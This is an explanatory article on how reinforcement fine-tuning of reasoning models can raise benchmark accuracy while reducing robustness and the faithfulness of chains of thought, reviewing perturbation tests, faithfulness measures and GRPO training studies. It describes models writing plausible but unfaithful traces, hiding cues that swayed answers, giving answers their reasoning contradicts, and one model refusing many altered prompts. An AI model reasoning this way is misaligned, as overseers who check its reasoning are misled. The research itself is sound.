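# How benchmark gains can hide losses of robustness and faithfulness in fine-tuned reasoning models

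## What do benchmark scores, perturbation tests and faithfulness checks measure?

A large language model is a computer program that produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, using probabilities learned from a very large body of writing. Developers often train such a model further, or fine-tune it, to work through a problem step by step in writing before it answers. The result is called a reasoning model, and the steps it writes are called its reasoning trace or chain of thought.

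Developers judge this training mostly by benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers, and by that measure it works. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) reported that reinforcement learning raised one model's score on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong high-school students, from 15.6% to 77.9%. The same training can also change a model's robustness and faithfulness, which benchmark scores don't measure. Robustness is how well a model's answers hold up when someone alters the question or its context. Faithfulness is the degree to which the trace reflects how the model reached its answer. Some studies find that one or the other falls while the benchmark score rises, but researchers disagree about how often this happens and whether fine-tuning is the cause.

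### Training a model to reason

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked a model what percentage of an invented population owns at least four televisions, if 30% of people own at least one and 24% of those owners own at least four. The model had five options, including 4.67% (C) and 7.2% (D). In its trace, it calculated 0.24 × 0.3 = 0.072 and correctly chose D.

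Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) would train the model to reproduce that worked solution. The example responses may come from people or from another model, and each training step makes an example's tokens a little more probable. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) compares training methods by the weight that each one puts on a piece of text. SFT doesn't use the model's own mistakes, and its weight is always 1, so training pushes the model towards every example and never away from any text.

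Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a name that comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), trains a model on its own attempts, which a simple program checks. Earlier reinforcement learning for chatbots used a reward model, a second network that scores responses, instead of this program. For a mathematics question, the program compares the final answer with the known one, and for a coding task it can run the code against test cases.

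A widely used algorithm for RLVR is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* introduced. The model writes several attempts at the same question, and the checker gives each one a reward. GRPO then computes a number called the advantage for each attempt:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

The algorithm makes attempts with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable. It also limits how much a single update can change the model and penalises drift from a reference copy.

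DeepSeek-AI sampled 16 attempts per question. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) sets out a version of GRPO in which the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. With that reward, if 4 of 16 attempts at the television question end in D, the right answer, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each right attempt then has an advantage of about +1.73, and each wrong attempt about −0.58. If 12 attempts were right, the advantages would be about +0.58 and −1.73, so a right attempt gets a larger advantage when right attempts are rarer. If all 16 are right, or all 16 wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

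When the reward depends only on the outcome, every token in an attempt receives the same advantage. Training therefore reinforces a lucky guess after muddled arithmetic as much as a clean derivation, and it penalizes all of a sound derivation that has a slip in the last line. *DeepSeekMath* also describes a variant that rewards individual steps, but DeepSeek-AI chose not to constrain the content of the reasoning when it trained the model that scored 77.9%. It rewarded only correctness and format, such as placing the trace between the required tags. DeepSeek-AI later added a reward for keeping the trace in a single language, which made traces more readable but slightly reduced performance.

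Developers also mix the two methods. The full DeepSeek-R1 model went through SFT on a few thousand examples, then reinforcement learning, then another round of each. A researcher who says that "fine-tuning" changed such a model has to specify which stage. The researcher then compares the model from before that stage with later checkpoints, which are copies saved during training.

### What a right answer leaves out

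Headline accuracy is the share of unaltered benchmark questions that a model answers correctly. On the television question, it records only that the model chose D. The model may have multiplied the two percentages or guessed, with a one-in-five chance of success. The question and its answer may also have been in the training data, a problem known as contamination. The score is the same in each case because it depends only on the final answer, not the trace.

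A high score on hard, previously unpublished questions, with answers the model must supply itself, is good evidence that the model can solve such questions in that form, since guessing and memory are unlikely to explain the whole score. It is weaker evidence that the model can solve similar questions. *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) presents a competition based on this distinction. Entrants receive a mathematics problem that a model has solved and a type of alteration, and must predict whether the model will fail on most of the altered versions. A model can therefore count as robust on one problem and brittle on another, even if it solved both.

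### Perturbation tests

A perturbation test alters a question or its context in a controlled way and measures how a model's answers change. Common alterations differ considerably in what the model must do and in what counts as a correct response.

Some perturbation tests **change the numbers** in a problem. If the television question said 35% instead of 30%, the method would stay the same but the answer would become 8.4%. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 questions from GSM8K, a popular set of grade-school word problems, into templates and generated 50 versions of each with new names and numbers. Accuracy fell across the 25 models they tested, and new numbers lowered it more than new names did. They suggested contamination as one explanation.

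However, a perturbation test also depends on what it holds constant. In *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) re-tested 20 of those models and found a statistically significant change in only 8. They also found that the new numbers tended to be larger than the originals, although Mirzadeh and colleagues had meant to keep the ranges close. Some of the drop may therefore reflect harder arithmetic rather than memorised questions.

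**Rewording and re-encoding** tests change a problem's text but keep its mathematics and answer fixed. In *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) applied 13 mechanical transformations to competition problems, such as spelling each word backwards or writing the problem into a grid along a snaking path, and told the model how to undo the change. Average accuracy fell by up to 54% among the open-weight models (those whose parameters anyone can download). GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro largely kept their accuracy, while Claude 4.6 Opus refused many of the altered prompts. Golikov and colleagues prefer this design to changing the numbers in a problem, because a model given new numbers may fail at arithmetic rather than reasoning. But a model may also fail to decode the altered text and never reach the mathematics, so they ran a separate experiment on unaltered problems.

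**Irrelevant or misleading context.** Mirzadeh and colleagues also added clauses that sound relevant but don't change the answer. In their best-known example, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The total is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. Such clauses cut accuracy by up to 65% in models from 2024.

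An extra clause also makes a question longer and adds another number, and either change might lower accuracy on its own. *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility* (2026) therefore pairs each distracting clause with a filler clause that uses the same number only as description. If accuracy drops further with the distractor than with the filler, the distractor's meaning caused the additional drop.

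A stronger perturbation adds false information to the prompt. In *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs*, Zhao, Shah and colleagues (2026) tested vision-language models, which answer questions about images, by placing a caption that pointed to a wrong option before the question. The image still determined the right answer, but accuracy dropped substantially.

Zhao and colleagues also began the model's reasoning with text that pointed to a wrong option, then let the model continue. A robust model would correct the error. Accuracy fell here too, but it improved when the inserted text ended with a cue such as "but I think".

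**Missing information.** The last kind of alteration makes the question unanswerable. In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) altered a problem in which someone erases one number from a list of consecutive whole numbers starting with 1. They deleted the words that fix the starting point, so many answers fit. The right response is "I don't know", which the prompt explicitly allowed. A model after ordinary reinforcement fine-tuning assumed a set of 18 numbers and answered 37. This test measures the refusal rate, the share of unanswerable questions the model declines to answer. A model that refused everything would get a perfect score, so the refusal rate needs to be reported with accuracy on answerable questions.

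### Plausible traces and faithful ones

A reasoning trace can read well and still misdescribe how the model got its answer. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) called an explanation plausible if it convinces people, and faithful if it accurately reflects the model's reasoning process. They warned that people can judge only plausibility, because anyone who knew how the model worked would not need the explanation. They worried, for example, that a judge might rely on a program's forecast of reoffending because the stated reasons sound right. They also argued for treating faithfulness as a matter of degree, since any readable explanation leaves something out.

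Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, give a clear example of reasoning that is plausible but not faithful. They asked models whether X is bigger than Y and, separately, whether Y is bigger than X. Some models systematically answered "Yes" to both and wrote a coherent argument each time. Each argument is plausible on its own, but the contradiction between them suggests that a bias towards "Yes" settled the answer and the argument came afterwards. The rate of this behaviour reached 13% in one production model but was only 0.37% in DeepSeek-R1.

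Nobody can read a model's decision process directly, so researchers use indirect tests of faithfulness. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that these tests rest on different assumptions and may capture different aspects of faithfulness. The television question can illustrate the four tests that are relevant here.

**Consistency** means that the conclusion of the trace matches the final answer. A trace that ends "so the answer is 7.2%, option D" fails if the final answer is C. Zhao and colleagues had a second language model make this comparison, and they call the result "faithfulness". But a trace made up after the fact can also match the answer, so, as they point out, agreement between the two does not reveal the model's internal process.

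**Causal dependence** means that the answer changes when someone shortens or alters the trace. Lanham and colleagues originated the truncation test, in which they cut the trace after each sentence, made the model answer from what was left, and checked whether the answer stayed the same. They also planted mistakes. In the television question, they changed 24% to 20%. The model continued from the mistake to 6%, which was not among the options, and chose C, 4.67%, instead of D, so its answer to this question depended on the trace. Truncation changed the answer more than 60% of the time on a set of algebra problems, but less than 10% of the time on grade-school science questions, most of which the model could answer without any trace.

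If a model still reaches the right answer after a mistake is planted in its trace, it scores well on a robustness test, but a test of causal dependence treats the unchanged answer as a sign that the trace had little influence on it. Only the text after the mistake can show whether the model corrected the error openly or reached the right answer despite what it had written.

A trace has **sufficiency** if a reader can recover the answer from it alone. "Take 24% of 30%, which is 0.24 × 0.3" is sufficient because anyone can finish the calculation, but "Combine the two percentages and pick the matching option" is not. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues, 2026) tests this by deleting the answer from the trace and giving the rest to another model, with and without the question, to see whether it reaches the same answer both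 times. A trace can have sufficiency without causal dependence, or the reverse, since a model may write out a complete calculation that had no influence on its answer, or rely heavily on notes too vague for anyone else to follow.

**Disclosure** tests check whether the trace mentions a cue that changed the answer. Turpin and colleagues introduced this test in 2023, and *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) describes a typical version. The researcher records the model's answer, say D, then picks another option at random, say C, and asks again with the sentence "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is C" in front of the question. Only cases where the model switches to C count. The model has disclosed the cue if the trace mentions the professor, but not if it only gives a calculation that arrives at C.

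In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) ran this kind of test on 12 open-weight reasoning models with six types of cue and found disclosure rates from 39.7% to 89.9%. A low rate means that people reading the traces would miss many hidden influences. It is less clear whether it also proves that the traces are unfaithful. Zaman and Srivastava argue that a trace compresses a lot of computation into a few sentences and may be incomplete without being false.

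### Absolute loss and widened gap

Suppose that researchers test a model on clean and on perturbed questions, before and after fine-tuning, and get these invented figures:

| | Clean questions | Perturbed questions | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 60% | 50% | 10 points |
| Fine-tuned model | 75% | 52% | 23 points |

An absolute loss means that the fine-tuned model scores lower on the perturbed questions than its starting model did. There is no absolute loss here, because perturbed accuracy rose from 50% to 52%. A widened gap means that the difference between clean and perturbed accuracy grows with fine-tuning, even if both scores rise. Here the gap more than doubles. If perturbed accuracy had fallen to 45%, there would also be an absolute loss, and the gap would be 30 points.

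Which of the two matters depends on the use. The fine-tuned model is slightly better for someone whose real questions resemble the perturbed ones. But anyone who relies on the benchmark score to predict performance on those questions is worse off, because the score now overstates it by 23 points, up from 10.

The gap can widen partly because the fine-tuned model starts from a higher accuracy. The starting model lost a sixth of its accuracy under perturbation, falling from 60% to 50%. If the fine-tuned model also lost a sixth, it would fall from 75% to 62.5%, and the gap would grow from 10 to 12.5 points. The other 10.5 points of the fine-tuned model's gap in the example need another explanation.

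Testing only the fine-tuned model cannot reveal either kind of change. A 23-point gap in that model could exist because training made it brittle or because it was always brittle. Shi and colleagues tested four models before and after reinforcement fine-tuning and recorded how often they declined to answer unanswerable questions. The refusal rate fell in every model, in some cases by more than 80%, which is an absolute loss.

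## What happens to a model's answers and reasoning during reinforcement learning?

Shi and colleagues compared models before and after fine-tuning, which shows that the models changed but not how the change developed. Zhao and colleagues tested five published vision-language models, then trained their own and measured accuracy, robustness and consistency at successive checkpoints. They report that reinforcement learning raises benchmark accuracy but can make reasoning traces less reliable and models easier to mislead. Their evidence about the traces is stronger than their evidence that models become easier to mislead.

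### Five models with a common starting point

The five published models all began as Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct, an open-weight model with about 7 billion parameters. Their developers then took different routes:

- SpaceR had SFT and reinforcement learning on spatial questions about videos, with a component that maps out where objects are.
- Video-R1 had SFT on about 165,000 worked examples, then a version of GRPO adapted to video.
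- Vision-R1 had SFT on about 200,000 traces that its developers produced with the help of DeepSeek-R1, then GRPO with measures to curb overlong reasoning.
- VLAA-Thinker also learned from DeepSeek-R1's traces, through both SFT and reinforcement learning.
- ViGoRL-Spatial had reinforcement learning that ties steps of the reasoning to coordinates in the image.

At least four of the five models went through supervised fine-tuning (SFT) as well as reinforcement learning, so their differences from the starting model can't be attributed to reinforcement learning alone.

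Most of the test questions are about where things are. 3DSRBench covers height, location and orientation in three dimensions. CV-Bench covers counts, depth and distance, and WhatsUp covers the position of objects relative to each other. Spatial-MM has about 2,000 multiple-choice questions about one or two objects, and roughly 310 "multihop" questions that take at least two steps and have no answer options.

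### Three changes to the prompt

Zhao and colleagues changed the text but not the image. One CV-Bench question asks how many chairs are in the image and offers 1, 2, 5 or 3. The Wrong-Caption prompt puts the false sentence "This is an image with five chairs" before the question. The Wrong-Think prompt puts the same false claim in the model's reasoning trace, which it starts by restating the question and asserting that the image displays five chairs. Stop-Think inserts a short, uninformative trace and closes it, so the model must answer without written reasoning.

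The two misleading prompts also have milder versions. One adds the disclaimer "But I could be wrong" to the caption, and the other ends the planted reasoning with a similar disclaimer.

Extra text of any kind might confuse a model, so the study used the uninformative caption "This is an image." as a control. This caption left accuracy almost unchanged, while a correct caption or a correct start to the reasoning raised it substantially. The models were therefore reacting to the content of the added text and not merely to a longer prompt.

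Adding the disclaimer to a correct caption lowered accuracy again. The disclaimer seems to have weakened the caption's influence whether the caption was correct or not. If it had made the models check the caption against the image, it should have done little harm when the caption was correct.

### How a judge scores consistency

Zhao and colleagues used Qwen3-32B to judge consistency, meaning whether an answer matched the last conclusion of its trace, regardless of whether the answer was right. A trace that reversed itself halfway could still pass. In one response, the trace concluded that a bedroom had one curtain, but the model chose the option for two. The judge marked the response inconsistent, even though two was the right answer.

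The judge marked a response as inconsistent if the final answer was missing or cut off, and as consistent if there was no reasoning trace. A model that stopped writing traces would therefore get a perfect consistency score as long as it gave complete answers.

Two more judges, GPT-OSS-120B and Llama 3.1 70B, scored the same responses. The share of responses on which all three judges agreed ranged from 89.2% on WhatsUp to 94.2% on CV-Bench. Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement corrected for chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, ranged from 0.81 to 0.88.

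Language models could share a blind spot, so comparing the judge with people is more informative than comparing it with other models. Eight annotators labelled 600 responses from SpaceR and ViGoRL-Spatial, with three people for each response. All three agreed on 92.3% of the responses, and the judge, Qwen3-32B, matched the majority on 91.8%. When they disagreed, the judge was usually stricter. It flagged 41 responses that people considered consistent and passed only 8 that they considered inconsistent, so about a fifth of its 208 flags were false alarms.

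Even by the human count, 175 of the 600 responses (29%) were inconsistent. Two-thirds of the sample came from prompts with planted reasoning, so the rate on ordinary questions may well be lower.

These checks show that the judge is good at recognising a mismatch between trace and answer. They don't test causal dependence or disclosure.

### Accuracy on unaltered questions

The five published models didn't beat their starting model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct, on every test. It scored 61.17% on the multihop part of Spatial-MM, and all five fine-tuned models scored lower. With about 310 questions, a score near 61% has a standard error of roughly 2.8 points, so a small shortfall in one model would be weak evidence of a real decline by itself.

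Three broader benchmarks give larger differences. MMBench covers general perception and common sense, MME-RealWorld everyday scenes, and V\* fine visual detail. Zhao and colleagues measured these accuracies, in per cent:

| Model | MMBench | MME-RealWorld | V\* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct (starting model) | 86.41 | 43.30 | 78.53 |
| SpaceR | 86.71 | 41.69 | 59.16 |
| Video-R1 | 85.77 | 39.03 | 54.45 |
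| Vision-R1 | 82.76 | 47.68 | 80.63 |
| VLAA-Thinker | 86.41 | 43.56 | 63.35 |
| ViGoRL-Spatial | 80.00 | 44.35 | 76.96 |

Nine of the fifteen fine-tuned scores are lower than the starting model's, five are higher and one is equal. On V\*, Video-R1 scores 24 points lower and SpaceR 19 points lower. For these models, ordinary accuracy on a different benchmark is enough to show a loss, without a perturbation test.

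The models' written reasoning did not consistently improve their accuracy. On MME-RealWorld, removing it with Stop-Think raised Vision-R1's accuracy by 4.2 points and ViGoRL-Spatial's by 3.9, but lowered VLAA-Thinker's by 6.4. On MMBench, no model's accuracy changed by more than 3 points.

### What misleading text does

Wrong captions and planted reasoning reduced accuracy more in the five open-weight models than in commercial models from OpenAI and Google. The milder prompts usually recovered only part of the loss. Accuracy also varied more between models with planted reasoning than with wrong captions. On MME-RealWorld and V\*, the accuracy of several models nearly collapsed, while others kept moderate accuracy.

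When a wrong caption led to a wrong answer, the trace usually agreed with the caption too, so most of these errors were consistent with the reasoning. Correct answers with a contradictory trace made up roughly 10–15% of responses to this prompt. Most correct responses described the image without mentioning the caption. That is reasonable, but it means high accuracy here shows an ability to disregard the caption, which doesn't require noticing a conflict and resolving it.

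Contradictions were more common with planted reasoning. In one case, the planted text placed some yellow apples at the top of the picture. SpaceR continued this reasoning and concluded that the apples were at the top, but then correctly answered "bottom right". This counts as a success on a robustness test but a failure on a consistency test. The more robust models in the study were often less consistent.

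Only a comparison with the starting model can show whether fine-tuning made these models easier to mislead. Zhao and colleagues made this comparison in a smaller experiment. They asked the models to draw a box around an object described by a short phrase, then added a false hint that the object was on the opposite side of the image. Each box's score is the area where it overlaps the true box, divided by the total area the two boxes cover. The first column below gives the share of boxes that scored at least 0.5 without a hint, and the other two give the relative fall in the average score.

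| Model | Boxes found, no hint | Fall with wrong caption | Fall with planted reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct (starting model) | 86.4% | 6% | not tested |
| VLAA-Thinker | 86.1% | 6% | 22% |
| SpaceR | 75.6% | 39% | 80% |
| Vision-R1 | 62.4% | 13% | 11% |
| Video-R1 | 49.7% | 52% | 19% |

SpaceR and Video-R1 were much easier to mislead with a caption than the starting model was, while VLAA-Thinker was not. SpaceR and Video-R1 were also less accurate than the starting model without any hint, so on this task they lost both robustness and accuracy instead of trading one for the other.

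A second pair of models showed the opposite effect. InternVL3-8B, from outside the Qwen2.5-VL family, lost 20% of its score when given the wrong caption, while SenseNova-SI, a version of it fine-tuned for spatial reasoning, lost only 2%. Fine-tuning therefore doesn't have a fixed effect on this kind of robustness. Misleading text lowered both models' accuracy on the multiple-choice benchmarks.

### Misled or merely unsure?

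A model that gives a wrong answer after a false hint may have been unsure and guessed. Zhao and colleagues tested this by adding the option "I'm not sure" to every question and telling the models to choose it when in doubt. The models rarely did. With a wrong caption, they chose it between 0.3% (Vision-R1) and 9.9% (ViGoRL-Spatial) of the time on average. With planted reasoning, SpaceR chose it 3.4% of the time, down from 6.3% on unaltered questions.

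Adding the "I'm not sure" option also tended to reduce accuracy slightly. SpaceR lost 6.4 points with planted reasoning, more than its rate of "I'm not sure" answers can explain, so the option must have changed some of its other answers too. These figures are averages over widely differing benchmarks, and the smaller changes are probably not meaningful.

A model's probabilities give a finer picture than its choices. When the model is about to answer a multiple-choice question, it assigns a probability *p* to each letter. Entropy measures how widely it spreads them:

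entropy = −Σ *p* log *p*

The sum runs over the available letters. Entropy is zero if one letter has all the probability and highest if all the letters are equally likely. With natural logarithms, a model that puts 97% on one of four letters and 1% on each of the others has an entropy of about 0.17, compared with a maximum of about 1.39. The entropy is the same whether or not the favoured letter is correct, so Zhao and colleagues also recorded the probability of the correct letter.

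For VLAA-Thinker and Vision-R1, planted reasoning drove the probability of the correct letter close to zero, but entropy changed only moderately. The models had moved most of their probability to a wrong letter rather than splitting it between the right letter and a wrong one. Adding "but" to the planted text returned much of that probability to the correct letter, which suggests that the models could still work out the answer from the image and that the text had overridden that answer.

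The probability a model gives the correct letter on the unaltered question also helps predict which answers will stay correct after a false hint. *Supplementary Material for On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs* (2026) measures this with AUROC, the chance that a question the model still gets right had a higher original probability than one it now gets wrong. A value of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss. With planted reasoning, AUROC was 0.945 for SpaceR, 0.883 for Video-R1 and 0.805 for ViGoRL-Spatial, but only 0.637 for Vision-R1 and 0.611 for VLAA-Thinker.

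The supplementary material describes the first three models as "stubborn experts" and the other two as having "brittle confidence", but those labels don't fit every task. When the models had to draw boxes, planted reasoning lowered the score of SpaceR, one of the "stubborn experts", by 80% and the score of Vision-R1, one of the "brittle" models, by only 11%.

### Accuracy and consistency during training

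The published models differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of reinforcement learning. Zhao and colleagues therefore trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct themselves with GRPO, without a round of SFT first. One set of runs used 32,000 spatial questions from a dataset called SAT2 and 15,000 counting questions from Pixmo-Count. Another added 2,100 geometry problems from Geometry3K, about 4% of the new total, because correct answers in geometry often depend on explicit reasoning. (A third set added true and false hints to the training questions, which improved accuracy with wrong captions but didn't stop consistency from drifting.)

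The model wrote eight attempts at each question. An attempt received a reward of 0.1 if its trace and answer were in the required tags, 1 if the answer was also correct, and 0 otherwise. The reward did not depend on whether the trace agreed with the answer.

Suppose all eight attempts at the curtain question have the right format and four of them give the correct answer, "two". The average reward is 0.55 and the standard deviation is 0.45, so each correct attempt gets an advantage of +1 and each wrong one gets −1. An attempt that counts one curtain in its trace but answers "two" gets +1, the same as an attempt that counts two. An attempt that counts one curtain and answers "one" gets −1. GRPO would therefore make the contradictory response more probable and the consistent but wrong one less probable. Training with this reward can reduce consistency between trace and answer, but won't necessarily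 do so.

Zhao and colleagues also set GRPO's usual penalty for drift to zero. The penalty might have slowed any change in the traces, but they didn't test whether it would.

Accuracy on unaltered questions rose during training, and the geometry problems raised it further on most benchmarks. Accuracy with wrong captions and with planted reasoning also rose steadily, but it stayed well below accuracy on unaltered questions when the training data contained no false hints. With Stop-Think, accuracy improved modestly and unevenly from one checkpoint to the next.

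Entropy fell throughout training with every prompt, including Stop-Think, which never appeared in the training data. Zhao and colleagues take this to be a general effect of rewarding accuracy, but they averaged entropy over correct answers only. Growing confidence in correct answers isn't a fault. To show that the model had become overconfident, they would need to track entropy for wrong answers too.

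The evidence on consistency comes from two curves, one showing accuracy and the other showing the share of all responses that are both correct and consistent. The gap between them is the share of responses that give the right answer after a trace that reaches a different one.

Suppose that 70% of an early checkpoint's responses are correct, and 66% are both correct and consistent, meaning that the reasoning supports the answer. At a later checkpoint, the figures are 80% and 70%. The gap between them has grown from 4 points to 10, and the proportion of correct answers with consistent reasoning has fallen from 94% to 87.5%. Accuracy has risen by 10 points, but the share of responses that are both correct and consistent has risen by only 4.

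Zhao and colleagues found that consistency often declined as training went on, even on unaltered questions. They published curves but no table of values for each checkpoint, so the size of the decline is hard to determine. Judging by the axis ranges in the supplementary material, any decline on unaltered questions was less than 15 points on four of the benchmarks and less than 20 on CV-Bench, and probably much smaller. The curves for these questions stop before step 500, while the entropy curves continue to about step 1,250.

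### How strong is the case for a trade-off?

These training runs give little support to the claim that reinforcement learning lowers robustness. Accuracy rose on perturbed questions, so there was no absolute loss. The gap between clean and perturbed accuracy may still have widened, but without figures for each checkpoint it is hard to say by how much, or whether it did so on every benchmark. The wrong-caption result for SpaceR and Video-R1 in the box-drawing experiment is stronger evidence of lost robustness, but both models also had SFT, and their training data differed from that in Zhao and colleagues' runs.

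The loss of consistency is better supported, because it appeared on unaltered questions and with different mixtures of training data, but its meaning is less certain. The distance between the two curves can grow without any good response getting worse. For example, a model might at first count one curtain and answer "one", then learn to give the correct answer, "two", while still counting one in its trace. The distance grows because the answer is now right but no longer matches the reasoning. This is an improvement for someone who needs only the answer, but a new problem for someone who checks answers by reading the reasoning, because the trace now supports an answer that the model didn't give.

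A fall in the number of responses that are both correct and consistent would be clearer evidence of damage. Zhao and colleagues describe declining consistency on unaltered questions as well as a drift relative to accuracy, so some of the change is probably such a fall. Their judge automatically passes responses without a reasoning trace, which might exaggerate the decline a little. The starting model had not been trained to write its reasoning between tags, so very early checkpoints could have received some of these passes. Since training rewarded the format directly, this should matter only near the beginning.

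Chance also strongly affected the results. Reinforcement learning involves random choices, such as which attempts the model samples, and a number called the seed determines them. Zhao and colleagues found "striking variability" between seeds, and the seed sometimes mattered more than the choice of training data. The benefit of adding geometry problems is therefore uncertain, particularly on benchmarks where the curves lie close together. The general decline in consistency is more credible than its exact size, which another laboratory may not reproduce.

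Kancheti, Kanade and colleagues report a similar pattern in *Faithful GRPO*. In models trained with RLVR and tested on seven spatial benchmarks, gains in accuracy often came with traces that contradicted the answer or had little basis in the image. *GRPO-CARE* (2026) added a bonus for traces that support the final answer and reported 24.5% higher consistency than with standard GRPO, along with better accuracy. Because this compares two kinds of training rather than a model before and after training, it shows that the choice of reward affects consistency, but not that standard GRPO lowered it.

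## How can accuracy rise when the written reasoning does not matter?

In the vision-language training runs, a correct answer earned the same reward whether or not the trace agreed with it. The reward also didn't depend on whether the trace influenced the answer. On the television question, a model could strongly favour option D before writing anything, then write a calculation that ends in D, and still earn the full reward.

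### Two routes to a right answer

A model writes its trace first and its answer second, so the probability of a whole response is the product of two factors:

P(trace and answer | question) = P(trace | question) × P(answer | question and trace)

The second factor depends on both the question and the trace, because the model still has the question when it answers. Training can therefore raise accuracy by teaching the model to write traces that lead to the right answer, or by making it better at answering directly from the question while still writing a trace it doesn't use.

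A right answer earns the same reward whether or not the model writes out the calculation. The reward therefore encourages useful written steps only if attempts that include them are right more often than attempts that don't.

### Measuring whether a trace matters

Yu and colleagues built two measures to find out how often this happens. Causal Importance of Reasoning (CIR) is a finer version of the truncation test. They cut a trace of *T* tokens after each token *k* and record *p*ₖ, the probability that the model then gives to the answer it eventually chose. They compare each *p*ₖ with *p*_T, the probability after the full trace, and average the differences:

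CIR = (1/*T*) × Σ JS(*p*ₖ, *p*_T)

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. Here each distribution has two outcomes, the chosen answer or anything else, and the divergence is

JS(*p*, *q*) = H((*p* + *q*)/2) − (H(*p*) + H(*q*))/2

where H is the entropy of a two-way outcome. With base-2 logarithms, JS is 0 when the two probabilities are equal and 1 when one of them is 0 and the other is 1.

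Here are two invented traces for the television question, each cut at four points to keep the sum short. Each figure is the probability of option D.

| Share of trace kept | Answer likely from the start | Answer likely only at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.90 | 0.20 |
| 50% | 0.90 | 0.20 |
| 75% | 0.95 | 0.20 |
| 100% | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| **CIR** | **0.003** | **0.36** |

In the right-hand column, the model is guessing among five options until the last quarter of the trace. The divergence is JS(0.20, 0.95), or about 0.48, at three of the four points and zero at the last, so the average is 0.36. In the middle column, the divergence at two points is JS(0.90, 0.95), which is only about 0.007.

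A low CIR has more than one possible cause. If a model worked out the answer in the first tenth of a trace and spent the rest checking it, the same probabilities would give a CIR below 0.05, even though the answer depended entirely on that first tenth. A value near zero is better evidence for Yu and colleagues' interpretation, that the model had settled on its answer before it started writing.

Their other measure, Sufficiency of Reasoning (SR), quantifies the sufficiency test. They delete the answer from a trace, then give the trace to a second model, GPT-4o-mini, once with the question and once without it. The trace scores 1 if the model's two answers match and 0 if they differ. SR is the average score over many questions.

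Yu and colleagues acknowledge that SR is lenient. A trace can skip steps and still score 1. A trace that copied out the question would also score well, so they made a stricter version that removes paraphrases of the question too. The choice of second model mattered little, since scores from GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4o-mini had a correlation of 0.97.

### Forty tasks with one small model

Yu and colleagues applied both measures to ReasoningGym, a collection of puzzle generators with an automatic checker for each task. They chose 40 tasks, including small sudokus, geometry and word sorting, on which Qwen2.5-3B (an open-weight model with about 3 billion parameters) had some success but much room to improve. For each task, they trained the model with GRPO on 20,000 questions, with eight attempts per question and traces of up to 1,024 tokens.

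CIR fell on 19 of the 40 tasks and SR fell on 17. By the end of training, CIR was below 0.1 on 18 tasks. The counts of declines include both small and large drops, so they are a rough guide to how much damage training did.

Tasks with a low SR before training tended to have a low SR afterwards (rank correlation 0.62), and the same was true of CIR, though less strongly (0.40). So on many tasks, training did not fix weaknesses already present in the starting model's traces.

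SR and CIR rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 points. SR fell on 63% of the tasks with smaller gains. Across all the tasks, gains in accuracy correlated with gains in SR (0.57), but their correlation with gains in CIR was only 0.17 and not statistically significant.

One of the tasks gives the model a small grid of numbers and a list of operations, such as removing a column, replacing every 8 with a 6, and mirroring the grid along a diagonal. After training, a typical trace went through the operations in order but never showed the grid, so no one could work out the answer from the trace alone. Cutting the trace short made little difference to the model's answer. Accuracy on this task can still improve, which Yu and colleagues attribute to shortcuts that skip the step-by-step work.

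The traces for advanced geometry problems, by contrast, came to include slopes, equations of lines and the point where the lines meet, and both CIR and SR rose.

### Training the model to answer directly

A low CIR means that a trained model's answers barely depend on its traces, but the model may still have needed to write traces during training to become accurate. To test this, Yu and colleagues repeated the training, changing only the prompt so that it required an immediate answer.

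On tasks where CIR and SR both ended below 0.15, the model trained to reason finished an average of 5.3 percentage points behind the model trained to answer directly. On tasks where either measure ended high, it finished 18 points ahead. Writing a trace therefore did not help on tasks where both measures were low, either during training or afterwards, but it helped substantially on the others.

A similar comparison in structural mechanics gave a less certain result. In *OraclePhys* (2026), a model trained by reinforcement learning to reason first scored 0.707 on 150 questions, while one trained to answer directly scored 0.760, but the difference was not statistically significant. The model trained to reason had also gone through an extra round of SFT to restore its ability to write traces, which alone had lowered its score by about 7 points.

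Controls of this kind can fail if the model reasons anyway. *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2026) describes three Qwen3 models that were trained with reinforcement learning while their thinking mode was off, and whose responses drifted towards the style of that mode. After training, the 8-billion-parameter model's response looked more like thinking than the original model's in 94% of comparisons. Yu and colleagues reduced this risk by forbidding any explanation in the prompt and allowing no tokens for a trace.

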